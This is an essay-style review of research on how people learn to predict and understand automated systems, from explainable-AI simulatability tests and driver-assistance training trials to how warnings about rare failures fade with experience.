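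A false belief like this can be harmless for months. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a user who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells a version-control program what to leave out. As long as the agent has no reason to open those files, the belief produces no wrong predictions. When the agent does open one, the user may send sensitive data to an outside company.

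### Asking what would change

Researchers who study explanations of AI call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways they test this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed. A forward question about the surveillance agent would be "Which ship will it fly to next?" A counterfactual question would be "It flew to this ship. Where would it have gone if you had told it to search the other half of the map?"

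The second question seems closer to a test of comprehension, because the answer depends on what caused the agent's choice. But it works only if the rival rules lead to different answers after the change. If the change puts the chosen ship slightly closer to the agent, the agent would still fly to it under both rules, so a player with the wrong rule passes.

Hase and Bansal were among the first to run both tests with careful controls. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted first without explanations and then with them, so the researchers could measure how much the explanations helped.

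The film-review network was right about 81 per cent of the time. A student who knew nothing about it could therefore have predicted its outputs about as often by reading each review and assuming the network would get it right. Hase and Bansal blocked this shortcut by choosing inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them. A student who assumed the network was always right would then make the wrong prediction on half of the forward test. Before seeing any explanations, students averaged about 63 per cent on the reviews and 71 per cent on the incomes, across both kinds of test.

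Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, and few helped. Listing the features that pushed an output up or down raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Showing the most similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about ten points (p = 0.032). Those were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

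In one of the failures, the network rated a review positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. In the counterfactual question, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't help anyone predict that the rating would turn negative. Manuals can have the same gap. A reader told only that a target recogniser finds vehicles on roads still doesn't know what it does with vehicles in a field.

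Newer experiments use language models, which can write fluent explanations of their answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

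Even without an explanation, people correctly predicted 82 per cent of the model's answers when the new question only swapped a word, such as "all" for "some". Many assumed that the model would give the same answer as before. When the new question reversed a condition behind the original one, accuracy was 36 per cent without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both worse than chance. The assumption that had helped people on the easier questions may have misled them on these.

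Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations can help users understand a model. Their human results support this only weakly, since a gain of two percentage points could easily be chance. They also describe participants who abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a plausible detail that had nothing to do with the model's next answer.

The case for explanations looks stronger if language models take the test in place of people. Hong and Roth's model judges improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average when they saw the explanations. But on the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with their yes/no predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would produce agreement half the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies another problem: a language model can make its prediction without using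 the explanation. A trainer who wants to know whether a manual works therefore still has to test it on people.

### Predicting an AI is different from working with one

Even a good prediction test measures only what people can do when prompted to think about the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared such a test with a real decision. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and the output of a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

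In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone given explanations saw two kinds. One showed four plates the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

On the prediction test, people correctly predicted 64 per cent of the AI's decisions with either kind of explanation. In the real task, when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63 per cent of the time with the similar plates but only 48 per cent with the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the prediction test would have missed this difference.

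Their preferences were no better a guide. In the prediction experiment, most people preferred the similar plates. In the real task, most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Hase and Bansal had similarly found that students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly after seeing it.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can glance at it and accept the recommendation. This is a reasonable account of their results, and it would apply even more to a pilot busy flying an aircraft. A trainee might predict a drone's behaviour perfectly in a classroom and never think to do so in the air. An assessor can only find out whether trainees use the knowledge they show on a prediction test by watching them work.

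### Knowing the rule and failing to apply it

People can also describe a system well but predict it badly. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller account of the experiment with a game-playing agent. The 124 participants were in four groups, which saw saliency maps, the agent's expected rewards, both or neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither when describing how the agent worked. Yet in some situations the group that saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group.

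The agent's method suggests how this could happen. For each action, the agent estimates several kinds of future gain and loss, adds them up and picks the action with the largest total. Suppose it expects +120 and −70 from attacking one enemy and +80 and −20 from attacking another. The totals are 50 and 60, so it attacks the second. Someone who understands the method but can't reproduce the agent's estimates might put the first loss at −55, get a total of 65 and predict the wrong attack. Anderson and colleagues also found that the two displays together placed a disproportionately high mental load on people, which probably made the agent harder to understand.

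A participant in another experiment had trouble even with the exact rules on the screen. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for stating what must happen and when. Participants were supposed to judge the rules valid only if every plan that obeyed them would win.

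People were right 45 per cent of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33 per cent. Siu and colleagues presented some of the rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Participants also tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. If so, the participants understood the words but checked only whether a win was possible, which is easier than checking that a loss was impossible. An operator reading a drone's rules might similarly imagine one successful flight and look no further.

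Many engineers recommend formal rules because people can read them, but Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on people outside the research team. A document can give readers a complete and accurate rule without enabling them to work out its consequences. This may partly explain why readers of the surveillance agent's model card did so poorly on questions about its targets.

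*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the earlier experiment, tested active learning as a possible remedy, having people work through the material instead of just reading it. According to its subtitle, the logic is "still tricky" even when people show their work. Siu and colleagues had also suggested displaying rules next to examples of the behaviour they produce, which would combine some of the benefits of reading a document with some of those of watching the system.

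### Feeling sure

Most people who misunderstand a system don't know that they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how a device worked and rate themselves again. The participants' ratings fell because trying to explain the device had shown them how much they didn't know.

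People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less, or not at all, when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts, procedures or the plots of films. People seem to be fairly good judges of whether they know a country's capital, but poor judges of whether they know how something works. One explanation is that people can work out a good deal about a device by looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they carry in their heads.

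Documentation and hands-on exposure could both make people think they understand a system better than they do. An operator who has watched an agent fly for an hour has seen it do many things that made sense at the time. A reader who has followed a clear explanation may feel able to reproduce it. In both cases, the feeling of understanding depends on having the agent's behavior or the explanation in front of them, and what they saw will be gone or look different when they need it.

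Expertise does not reliably help people recognize when they are wrong. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to be more accurate, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and about equally so. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong, though the difference was too small to be much use. If an expert is equally confident in right and wrong answers, a supervisor can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

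### Two manuals with similar scores

Asking people for their reasons can reveal differences that a score doesn't show. In an experiment published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2026, 38 people had 20 minutes to learn about four driver-assistance features of a Mercedes E-Class. Half read the manual as a PDF. The other half asked questions of an AI system that searched the same manual and answered from it, with citations.

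Before and after studying, everyone took a test of 44 multiple-choice questions. Forty were about single features, and four were about how features affect one another, such as what happens to the lane-change assistant when the steering assistant is in passive mode. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. On the four questions about how features interact, the AI group averaged 86.4 per cent and the PDF group 81.7 per cent (p = 0.36). With 19 people in each group, the experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five.

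Participants also wrote a sentence or so explaining each choice. The researchers analysed the explanations for the combined questions with a topic model, which sorts text into themes based on words that tend to occur together. A theme about features working "together" or "in conjunction" made up a larger share of the AI group's explanations than of the PDF group's, by 4.2 percentage points. The PDF group's explanations contained more about what single features do, by 2.4 points.

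The researchers interpret this as more sophisticated thinking about the whole system. It may be, but a topic model measures which words people use, not whether their reasoning is right. If a chatbot often writes that two features "work together", people could pick up the phrase without understanding the idea. The analysis also accounted for each person's group and whether an explanation came before or after training, but apparently not for which explanations came from the same person, and that can make a difference look more certain than it is. The 4.2-point difference is also small compared with the 14.5-point rise in the same theme from before to after training.

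The *Human Factors* study shows that a multiple-choice test may not reveal how people reached their answers, and that written reasons are worth collecting if someone checks whether they are correct. No one drove a car in the experiment, and the second test came straight after the studying, so it doesn't show whether either manual would help a driver a month later. It also doesn't settle how AI tutors compare with paper in general. *The impact of LLM chatbots on learning outcomes* (Murtaza, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that people who learned about driver assistance with ChatGPT scored on average 11 per cent higher than those who used paper.

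### When prediction is enough

In many jobs, misunderstanding how a system works doesn't matter much if people can predict what it will do. A warehouse worker needs to know that a robot stops when somebody steps in front of it. The worker doesn't need to know whether it detects people with a camera or a laser unless the lights go out, when a camera might not work.

There is also a more theoretical case for using prediction to test understanding. Hase and Bansal hold that being able to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs indicates an understanding of why it behaves as it does. If someone predicted correctly in every kind of situation, including altered and unusual ones, a critic would have little reason to doubt their understanding. On this view, the test given to the player with the wrong rule was too easy, and the remedy is a harder prediction test.

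Much of the gap between predicting a system and understanding it disappears when the test includes cases where rival beliefs about the system lead to different predictions. For a large neural network, whose rule nobody can state, predicting well across a wide range of cases may be the most an operator can achieve.

But ordinary accuracy is not enough when a person's errors have serious consequences. Someone who has learned a wrong rule that agrees with the true one 999 times in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of answering 50 random questions correctly. The mistake doesn't matter if the one exception only makes a drone arrive a few seconds late. But if the drone turns across the path of the pilot's own aircraft, the squadron needs to find the mistake before the flight, and random questions will almost never reveal it.

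Correct prediction is also not enough for an operator who has to change what the system does. To redirect the agent, a player has to know which of its settings caused the turn, but can guess turns correctly without knowing this. Similarly, an operator has to know what caused a near miss to judge whether that cause is likely to recur.

### What a better test would include

A trainer could collect the wrong rules that people believe, either from interviews or from what earlier trainees wrote. The trainer could then run the system through a few hundred simulated situations and keep, as diagnostic cases, those where a wrong rule incorrectly predicts what the system does. This works even for a neural network, because the trainer needs to know only what the network does in each situation, not why. Asking trainees to click on the ship they expect the agent to choose, instead of offering them two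 options, would make lucky guesses rarer.

Some questions should cover kinds of situation that appeared in neither the document nor the practice. A trainee who has only seen the map divided in half might get one with five sectors, or one with no eligible ships left. The trainer should report scores on these questions separately. If the trainer averages 30 ordinary questions with three unfamiliar ones, a trainee can get all three unfamiliar ones wrong and still score 91 per cent.

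Trainees should also write down their reasons. Markers who don't know how each person was trained should judge whether those reasons are correct, ignoring how technical they sound. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the food task, the participants' preferences resembled those from the prediction experiment, and the researchers suspect that talking made them think harder. It is therefore safer to collect all the predictions before asking for reasons.

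Each prediction needs a confidence rating. Comparing a person's average confidence when right and when wrong is useful because someone who is equally confident on average in both cases cannot tell when to ask for help. Asking for a second rating after people write down their reasons would roughly measure the illusion of explanatory depth, because a large drop in confidence means they had overestimated what they could explain.

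Finally, the trainer should repeat the test after a delay, using new situations that depend on the same rules, so that nobody can pass by remembering the answers. Even within a single session, some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember in one phase what they had learned in the one before. A pilot who trains in March and first flies with the drone in June should take the second test in June.

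## What do drivers learn from a manual, a tutorial or a demonstration?

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car when necessary to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead. Partial automation also steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

Drivers feel the car brake or turn, but they can't see what its software has detected. Cruise control, like the surveillance agent, has a target. It responds only to vehicles that its sensors have recognised, and it may lose track of the one in front in a sharp bend. If the car then speeds up, the driver feels the same acceleration as on a clear road. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) cites road tests by the motoring association AAA in which five partial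 automation systems went wrong about once every eight miles, for example by leaving the lane or failing to slow down.

Researchers have compared many ways of preparing drivers for these systems. Several tested what people knew and then watched the same people in a simulator, so their results can show whether a method that improves knowledge also improves behavior.

### What people know afterwards

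McDonald, Reyes and colleagues (2017), in *Driver Understanding of ADAS and Evolving Consumer Education*, compared reading a manual with watching a demonstration. Their 120 drivers were new to the five systems in the test car, which included cruise control and an assistant that steers a drifting car back into its lane. One group read an abridged manual covering only those systems. Another rode as passengers for about 40 minutes while an experienced driver demonstrated each system and a recording explained it. The other two groups did both, in opposite orders.

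Everyone answered the same 22 multiple-choice questions before and after reading the manual or taking the ride. Afterwards, the readers averaged 15.4 correct answers and the passengers 15.7. With 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one question in the manual's favour to nearly two in the ride's, so a large advantage for either is unlikely.

People who did both finished with 16.9 if they read first and 17.8 if they rode first. McDonald and colleagues found that the four groups' gains did not differ significantly, although their final scores did (p = 0.018). The final scores are probably the better guide, because people averaged six correct answers before the visit, about one more than guessing would have produced, so subtracting the earlier score mostly subtracts luck. But doing both took longer, up to two and a half hours for the whole visit,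 and a second look at the manual might have helped as much as the ride.

Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) compared two documents in *How Does Training Influence Use and Understanding of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*. Some of their 24 drivers read text about cruise control from owner's manuals. Others studied a diagram with a circle for each state the system can be in, such as on or off, and lines showing which control moves it from one state to another. A third group read a sham text about different systems.

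The manual and diagram groups each improved significantly on a survey about cruise control, and the sham group didn't. This doesn't prove that the documents worked, because an improvement can be significant in one small group and not in another without the groups really differing. When Pradhan and colleagues compared the three groups directly, the type of training had no significant effect. They say in their abstract that text produced the greater improvement, but their results don't establish this.

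Zhang and colleagues had some learners drive, which neither of these trials did. They gave all 60 drivers the same facts about cruise control, lane keeping and partial automation. Half learned from a video and half in a real car on a one-mile test track. In each group, some people watched a demonstration and others practised. Those in the video group practised by answering questions during the video, and those in the car group by driving with an instructor beside them.

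Zhang and colleagues conclude that people learned more from training in the car, but their averages provide little support for this. Across the three systems, people trained in the car scored 77 per cent before training and 91 per cent afterwards, while the video groups went from 73 per cent to 87. All four groups gained about 14 points.

The car's advantage appears only when the analysis adjusts for the fact that people who start with high scores have less room to improve. The adjustment is reasonable, but the analysis also seems to treat each driver's three scores as if they came from three different people, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. Driving the car also didn't teach people noticeably more than sitting in it. Those who drove finished at 89 per cent, and those in the passenger seat at 93.

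The clearest result against written material comes from Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?* They gave 30 people a written guide, a video or an interactive guide to conditional automation, which drives by itself in certain conditions and lets drivers do something else until it signals them to take over. The three groups did about equally well on questions of fact. The video and interactive groups both did better than the readers on strategy, and the video group also did better than the readers on procedures.

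The video and the interactive guide both worked through situations in which a driver might use the system. This may explain their advantage better than the medium does, and a manual could include the same situations. When researchers have kept the content the same or nearly the same, as in the ride-along trial and the comparison of a Mercedes manual with a chatbot, people who read the material have scored about as well on knowledge tests as people who learned it in other ways.

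People may nevertheless feel they have learned more from a video. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, people who got multimedia material felt more familiar with the technologies than those who got only the owner's manual. Participants were still less sure of specifics, such as how to activate a system or when to use it.

### Working the controls

A driver who knows what a system does may still fumble when switching it on at speed. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, tested this with 24 people in a BMW simulator. The simulated car offered partial and conditional automation, each with its own rules for when a driver could switch it on.

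One group read general information about the systems, another read an owner's manual, and the third took an interactive tutorial, a seven-question quiz on how to operate the car. Each participant had up to ten minutes. Participants then drove, following recorded instructions to switch between modes. Their performance was rated from 1, for a quick and trouble-free switch, to 5, for needing the experimenter's help.

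| Task | General information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| From manual driving to partial automation | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| From manual driving to conditional automation | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| From partial to conditional automation | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| From conditional back to partial automation | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

The manual and the tutorial both helped people switch on partial automation, but neither helped them return to it from conditional automation. The manual helped more with going straight to conditional automation, while the tutorial helped more with moving up to it from partial automation.

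The tutorial helped little with going straight to conditional automation, although three of its seven questions covered that, and it helped more with moving up, which only two covered. The amount of practice therefore does not seem to explain where the tutorial helped. Forster and colleagues did not set out to compare the two methods with each other, and they point out that the methods differ in too many ways to trace a difference in results to one cause. Each average in the table comes from only about eight people. The safest reading is that ten minutes with either method was better than general information for some tasks, and that results on one task are not enough to judge a method.

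Their questionnaire asked how strongly people agreed that each system had a speed limit. Conditional automation would not run above 130 kilometres an hour, while partial automation had no such limit. People who had read only the general information tended to have this backwards. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, their average agreement was 5.0 for partial automation and 4.0 for conditional automation. Manual readers averaged 2.6 and 6.3, and tutorial users averaged 2.6 and 6.1. The manual and the tutorial evidently both taught people which system had the limit.

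For simple operations, preparation may hardly matter. Pradhan and colleagues asked their drivers to change the speed or following distance during a simulated drive. The diagram group did this correctly 77.5 per cent of the time, the sham group 75 per cent and the manual group 72.5 per cent. Every group had just heard how the cruise control worked and taken a short practice drive, and those few minutes may have been enough to remove any advantage from reading. The researchers also suspect that the tasks were too easy to reveal differences in understanding.

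### Taking over

Practice looks more useful when people have to take back control unexpectedly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had used the interactive guide were the fastest to use the car's controls when a request to take over came without warning, though they were no quicker to look. They also steered better afterwards and spent more time watching the road while the automation was unreliable.

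When each group was compared with the readers on the written test, the video group did at least as well as the interactive group. If that test had been the only measure, a trainer would have had no reason to prefer the interactive guide. Thirty people are too few to settle the matter, but rehearsing a takeover could plausibly teach drivers something that knowing the procedure does not.

*First encounters with the automated vehicle* (2023) also found that drivers with adequate knowledge can differ in performance. Half of its 32 participants received a tutorial during their first drive in a simulated automated car, and the other half got the same information before setting off. Three weeks later, everyone drove again without help. Both groups had adequate mental models, but those who had learned during the drive coped better when the system failed without alerting them.

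That experiment suggests that an explanation is more useful when drivers get it in the situation it describes. It doesn't show that driving works better than reading, because everyone drove the car on the first day. The three-week gap also makes this evidence unusually valuable, since most of the other trials tested people on the same day, before they had time to forget limits they rarely met.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging about practice. After training, their drivers faced nine situations in a simulator, including fog, a dark tunnel and sharp bends. The correct response was to recognise that a system had reached its limit and press a button or brake. The video groups responded correctly in 70 per cent of cases and the groups trained in the car in 67 per cent. Neither the place of training nor the chance to practise made a significant difference. The experiment had no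 untrained group, so it cannot show whether training improved decisions at all.

The drivers had learned the limits well enough to score about 90 per cent on the knowledge test, but they crashed in 28 of the 540 trials. Twelve of the crashes happened in a sharp bend with cruise control on. All four kinds of training had covered sharp bends, but some drivers apparently still relied on the system to slow the car.

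Some of the other "wrong" decisions may have been sensible, because only the heavy-traffic situation included a real failure. A driver who left a system on in fog and saw it keep working still counted as having made a mistake. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a few participants said they had left systems on because they could see them still working.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training in the car helps most in situations like those on the track, while a video can prepare people for a wider range. Three of the nine simulator situations resembled the track, which had a sharp bend and roadworks. In those three, people trained in the car were right 72 per cent of the time and the video groups 66 per cent. In the other six, the video groups were right 73 per cent of the time and people trained in the car 65 per cent. The results fit this idea, but the car group's whole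 advantage in the three similar situations comes from a single bend, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

People who had driven the real car took almost ten seconds on average to switch off cruise control when they were right to do so, compared with under six for those who had been passengers. They also trusted the systems least, averaging 52 on a trust questionnaire, against 62 for the passengers and 66 for people who had practised with the video. Three laps in an unfamiliar car may have taught them healthy caution or just left them flustered. The second explanation is at least as likely, since they made no better decisions than anyone else.

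Adding feedback to lessons has also improved drivers' knowledge more clearly than their decisions. In their earlier experiment, with 60 other drivers, Zhang and colleagues told one group the right answers to a knowledge test before showing them a training video. That group's score on cruise control then rose by 29 points, while the other groups gained 11 or 12. However, the second test repeated the questions whose answers that group had been told. In the simulator, all three groups made the right decision about 70 per cent of the time.

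*Driver Instruction for Automated Vehicles* (Feinauer, Groh and Petzoldt, 2022) reports a similar result from an online experiment with 193 people. Those who answered quiz questions with feedback as they read did better on a knowledge questionnaire than those who only read (p = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly when they had to say what the car would do in pictured situations and choose the right reaction. The quiz group averaged 8.2 correct answers out of 15, and the readers averaged 7.4.

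### Who actually used the system?

In three of the six main trials, participants had no chance to operate the system during the lessons, so those trials did not compare documents with hands-on exposure.

| Trial | Most active form of preparation | Did learners operate the system? |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | Riding as a passenger | No |
| Forster and colleagues | A quiz on a screen | No |
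| Pradhan and colleagues | Studying a diagram | Only in a short practice drive that everyone took |
| Chen and colleagues | An interactive guide | They practised chosen situations |
| *First encounters with the automated vehicle* | A tutorial during a simulated drive | Yes, in both groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | Driving a car on a test track | Yes, with an instructor |

Even the last three are closer to guided practice than to hands-on exposure, because someone chose the situations or explained them. None of the six trials included a group that learned only by driving the car. The training round in the surveillance experiment is a better test of unguided learning.

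The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that most road users preferred learning by trial and error to watching videos or reading the owner's manual. Confident road users in its research were more likely to own a car with cruise control or lane keeping, and used these systems more often. But owning either system did not seem to go with a stronger mental model. Ordinary use may therefore make people more confident without making their understanding more accurate, though the comparison can't prove this, since people who buy such cars may differ from those who don't.

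Some owners don't start learning to use a driver-assistance system because they don't know their car has it. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. About 17 per cent wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 per cent that it had no lane keeping. People who were correct and confident often said that they had used the system before or that a dealer had explained it. Some drivers may therefore need a short explanation before they can learn by experience.

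### How much like a learned system is a car?

Engineers wrote the rule that cruise control uses to adjust speed and distance, but the software that finds lane lines and vehicles in a camera image is often a trained neural network. Owner's manuals therefore list conditions in which detection may fail, such as fog, glare or worn paint, much as a pilot's documentation might state that a target recogniser misses vehicles under snow.

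But a car is a much easier case than a surveillance agent, because it has a handful of modes and the driver sets its goal. Drivers can see most of the listed weaknesses through the windscreen. They also know how a car ought to move, so they can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Someone working with a surveillance agent has no such standard for judging which ship it should visit next. The trials are therefore better evidence about teaching people a system's modes, settings and known limits than about teaching them how it chooses between targets.

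One of Zhang and colleagues' simulator situations comes closer to that harder problem. Lane keeping relies on a camera that detects the lines on the road. When the lines were faded, 49 of the 60 drivers responded correctly, but only ten did when a vehicle in front hid a line. The cause is the same in both cases, so many drivers may have learned "faded paint" as an item on a list without understanding that the camera has to detect the line. They may also have thought it wasn't worth pressing a button when a line was hidden only for a moment. Asking them why they left the system on would have helped to separate these explanations.

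## What happens to warnings about failures that people never meet?

If a system fails once in 200 uses, someone who practises with it 50 times has about a 78 per cent chance of never seeing it fail. The chance that a single use goes well is 0.995, and 0.995 to the power of 50 is about 0.78. Practice alone will therefore teach most people that the system doesn't fail. A trainer would have to schedule about 600 uses to give each trainee a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

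Trainees who do meet a failure will also misjudge how often failures happen, because one failure in 50 uses suggests a rate of 2 per cent, four times the true one. Fifty uses are too few for an accurate estimate, but 40 trainees who pooled their records would have 2,000 uses and probably about ten failures, from which somebody could write a useful warning.

Many systems also fail in more than one way. If a system has five weaknesses, each of which shows up independently in one use out of 200, about 71 per cent of trainees will meet at least one of them in 50 uses, but only about one in 1,900 will meet all five. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that failures turn up at random. However long a pilot practises in summer, they won't see a target recogniser miss vehicles under snow.

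A manual can list all five weaknesses on one page. Drivers in the trials described earlier learned such lists fairly well, but most took the test the same day. An operator has to remember the list, and still believe it, after months in which nothing on it has happened.

### Reading the odds and living with them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways of learning about a risk. People can decide from a description, such as a weather forecast or the leaflet in a packet of pills, but when they have no such summary, as when crossing a busy street, they can only go by their own experience.

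Psychologists use simple gambles to compare learning from descriptions with learning from experience. One group reads the odds, while the other works them out by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing what each press pays. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds take the certain loss, as if they overestimated the chance of the large loss, while most people who learn by pressing buttons take the gamble, as if they underestimated it.

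Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. For outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less, the two groups' choices differed by 13.3 percentage points on average.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute about what causes the gap. Some researchers attribute it to sampling error, because people who press the buttons only a few times may never see the rare loss, just as most trainees never see a failure in 50 uses. Others think that people also neglect rare events they have seen. Showing every trainee a failure should be enough if the cause is sampling error, but if people also neglect what they have seen, a trainee could see the failure and later ignore it. Hertwig and Wulff think the neglect can persist despite plenty of experience, for example when a doctor relies on the last few patients and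 forgets the many before them.

Operators usually have both kinds of information, since they read the manual and then use the system. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often outweighs the description, and that people sometimes ignore the description altogether. For example, when people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first, but switch to preferring the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. The gamble has a 77 per cent chance of producing no loss in five rounds, so many of them change their minds before they have seen the large loss they feared.

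Warnings also have more influence when they come before the first choice than when they come after a run of safe choices, which is a reason to have people read the manual first.

Few researchers have looked for this gap with automated systems. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) had people identify phishing emails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied whether participants read a description of the detector's reliability and whether they got feedback as they went. Feedback brought both people's stated trust and the trust they showed in their behavior closer to the detector's real reliability, while the description raised only their stated trust.

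This fits the general pattern, but the detector's errors were common. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues likewise found that, among 577 people, those who saw more mistakes used a generative AI system less. The lowest error rate they tested was 10 per cent, 20 times the rate of one failure in 200. Neither experiment can show what people do about a failure they have read about but never seen, and the best evidence on that comes from drivers.

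### Warnings that fade on the road

Matthias Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes an experiment that Beggiato and Josef Krems published in 2013. In six weeks, 51 people drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times with adaptive cruise control. They all used the same system, but 17 had read a correct description of it, 17 had read one that left out its problems, and 17 had read one that added problems it didn't have.

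Over the three drives, the other two groups' beliefs moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Drivers who hadn't been told about the real problems learned of them by experiencing them, and drivers who had read about imaginary problems tended to stop believing in them.

Beggiato also measured whether drivers acted on what they believed. Everyone had a visual side task while driving, and the study assumed that people who expected trouble would do less of it. Drivers with the correct description did less of the task when a problem was likely. Drivers with the idealised description did so only after a problem had surprised them once. Those who expected imaginary problems had already become less watchful by the second drive.

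Drivers are right to forget a warning about a problem that doesn't exist, but they can't tell it from a warning about a real problem that hasn't come up yet. A follow-up on real roads suggests that drivers also forget warnings about real problems. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive one route ten times in two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget limits that they had read about in the manual but never met on the route.

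Safe driving may not have caused the loss. People forget much of what they read within two months anyway, and all 15 drivers kept driving, so there was no non-driving group to compare them with. A group that read the manual but did not drive would show whether uneventful trips undermine a warning or merely fail to refresh it. The two problems could need different remedies, because a reminder should restore what a driver has forgotten, but a driver who has decided that the warning was exaggerated may dismiss the reminder too.

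Ordinary owners encounter more varied situations than people who drive one route ten times, and they do learn about the system's limits. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved over six months, mostly because they learned more about what the system can't do.

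People who already knew a lot improved, but owners with little knowledge did not, and some understood the system less well at the end than at the start. Some of these less knowledgeable owners were highly confident anyway, so they had little reason to open the manual again.

The researchers also compared the owners with drivers from an earlier study. After six months, the owners understood the system better than drivers who had received only nominal training, but not as well as those who had received thorough training. Six months of use apparently taught people less than thorough training did, though the two studies had different participants. The owners had also taken the knowledge test six times by then, and may have learned from its questions which limits to look out for.

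### Letting people see the system fail

A trainer can stage a rare failure instead of waiting for one. Psychologists in Berlin tried this with a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system sometimes breaks down. An automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, identifies the cause and recommends a repair. The aid can fail by raising no alarm or by identifying the wrong cause. The operator can catch either failure by checking gas flows and tank levels, but has to click to see each reading.

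Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the other half.

In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, earlier the same day, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training.

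When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the difference had gone. The fault was overlooked by 22 per cent of the warned group and again by 18 per cent of the others. The warned group had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. If failures are staged in training, people can make that first mistake where it does no harm.

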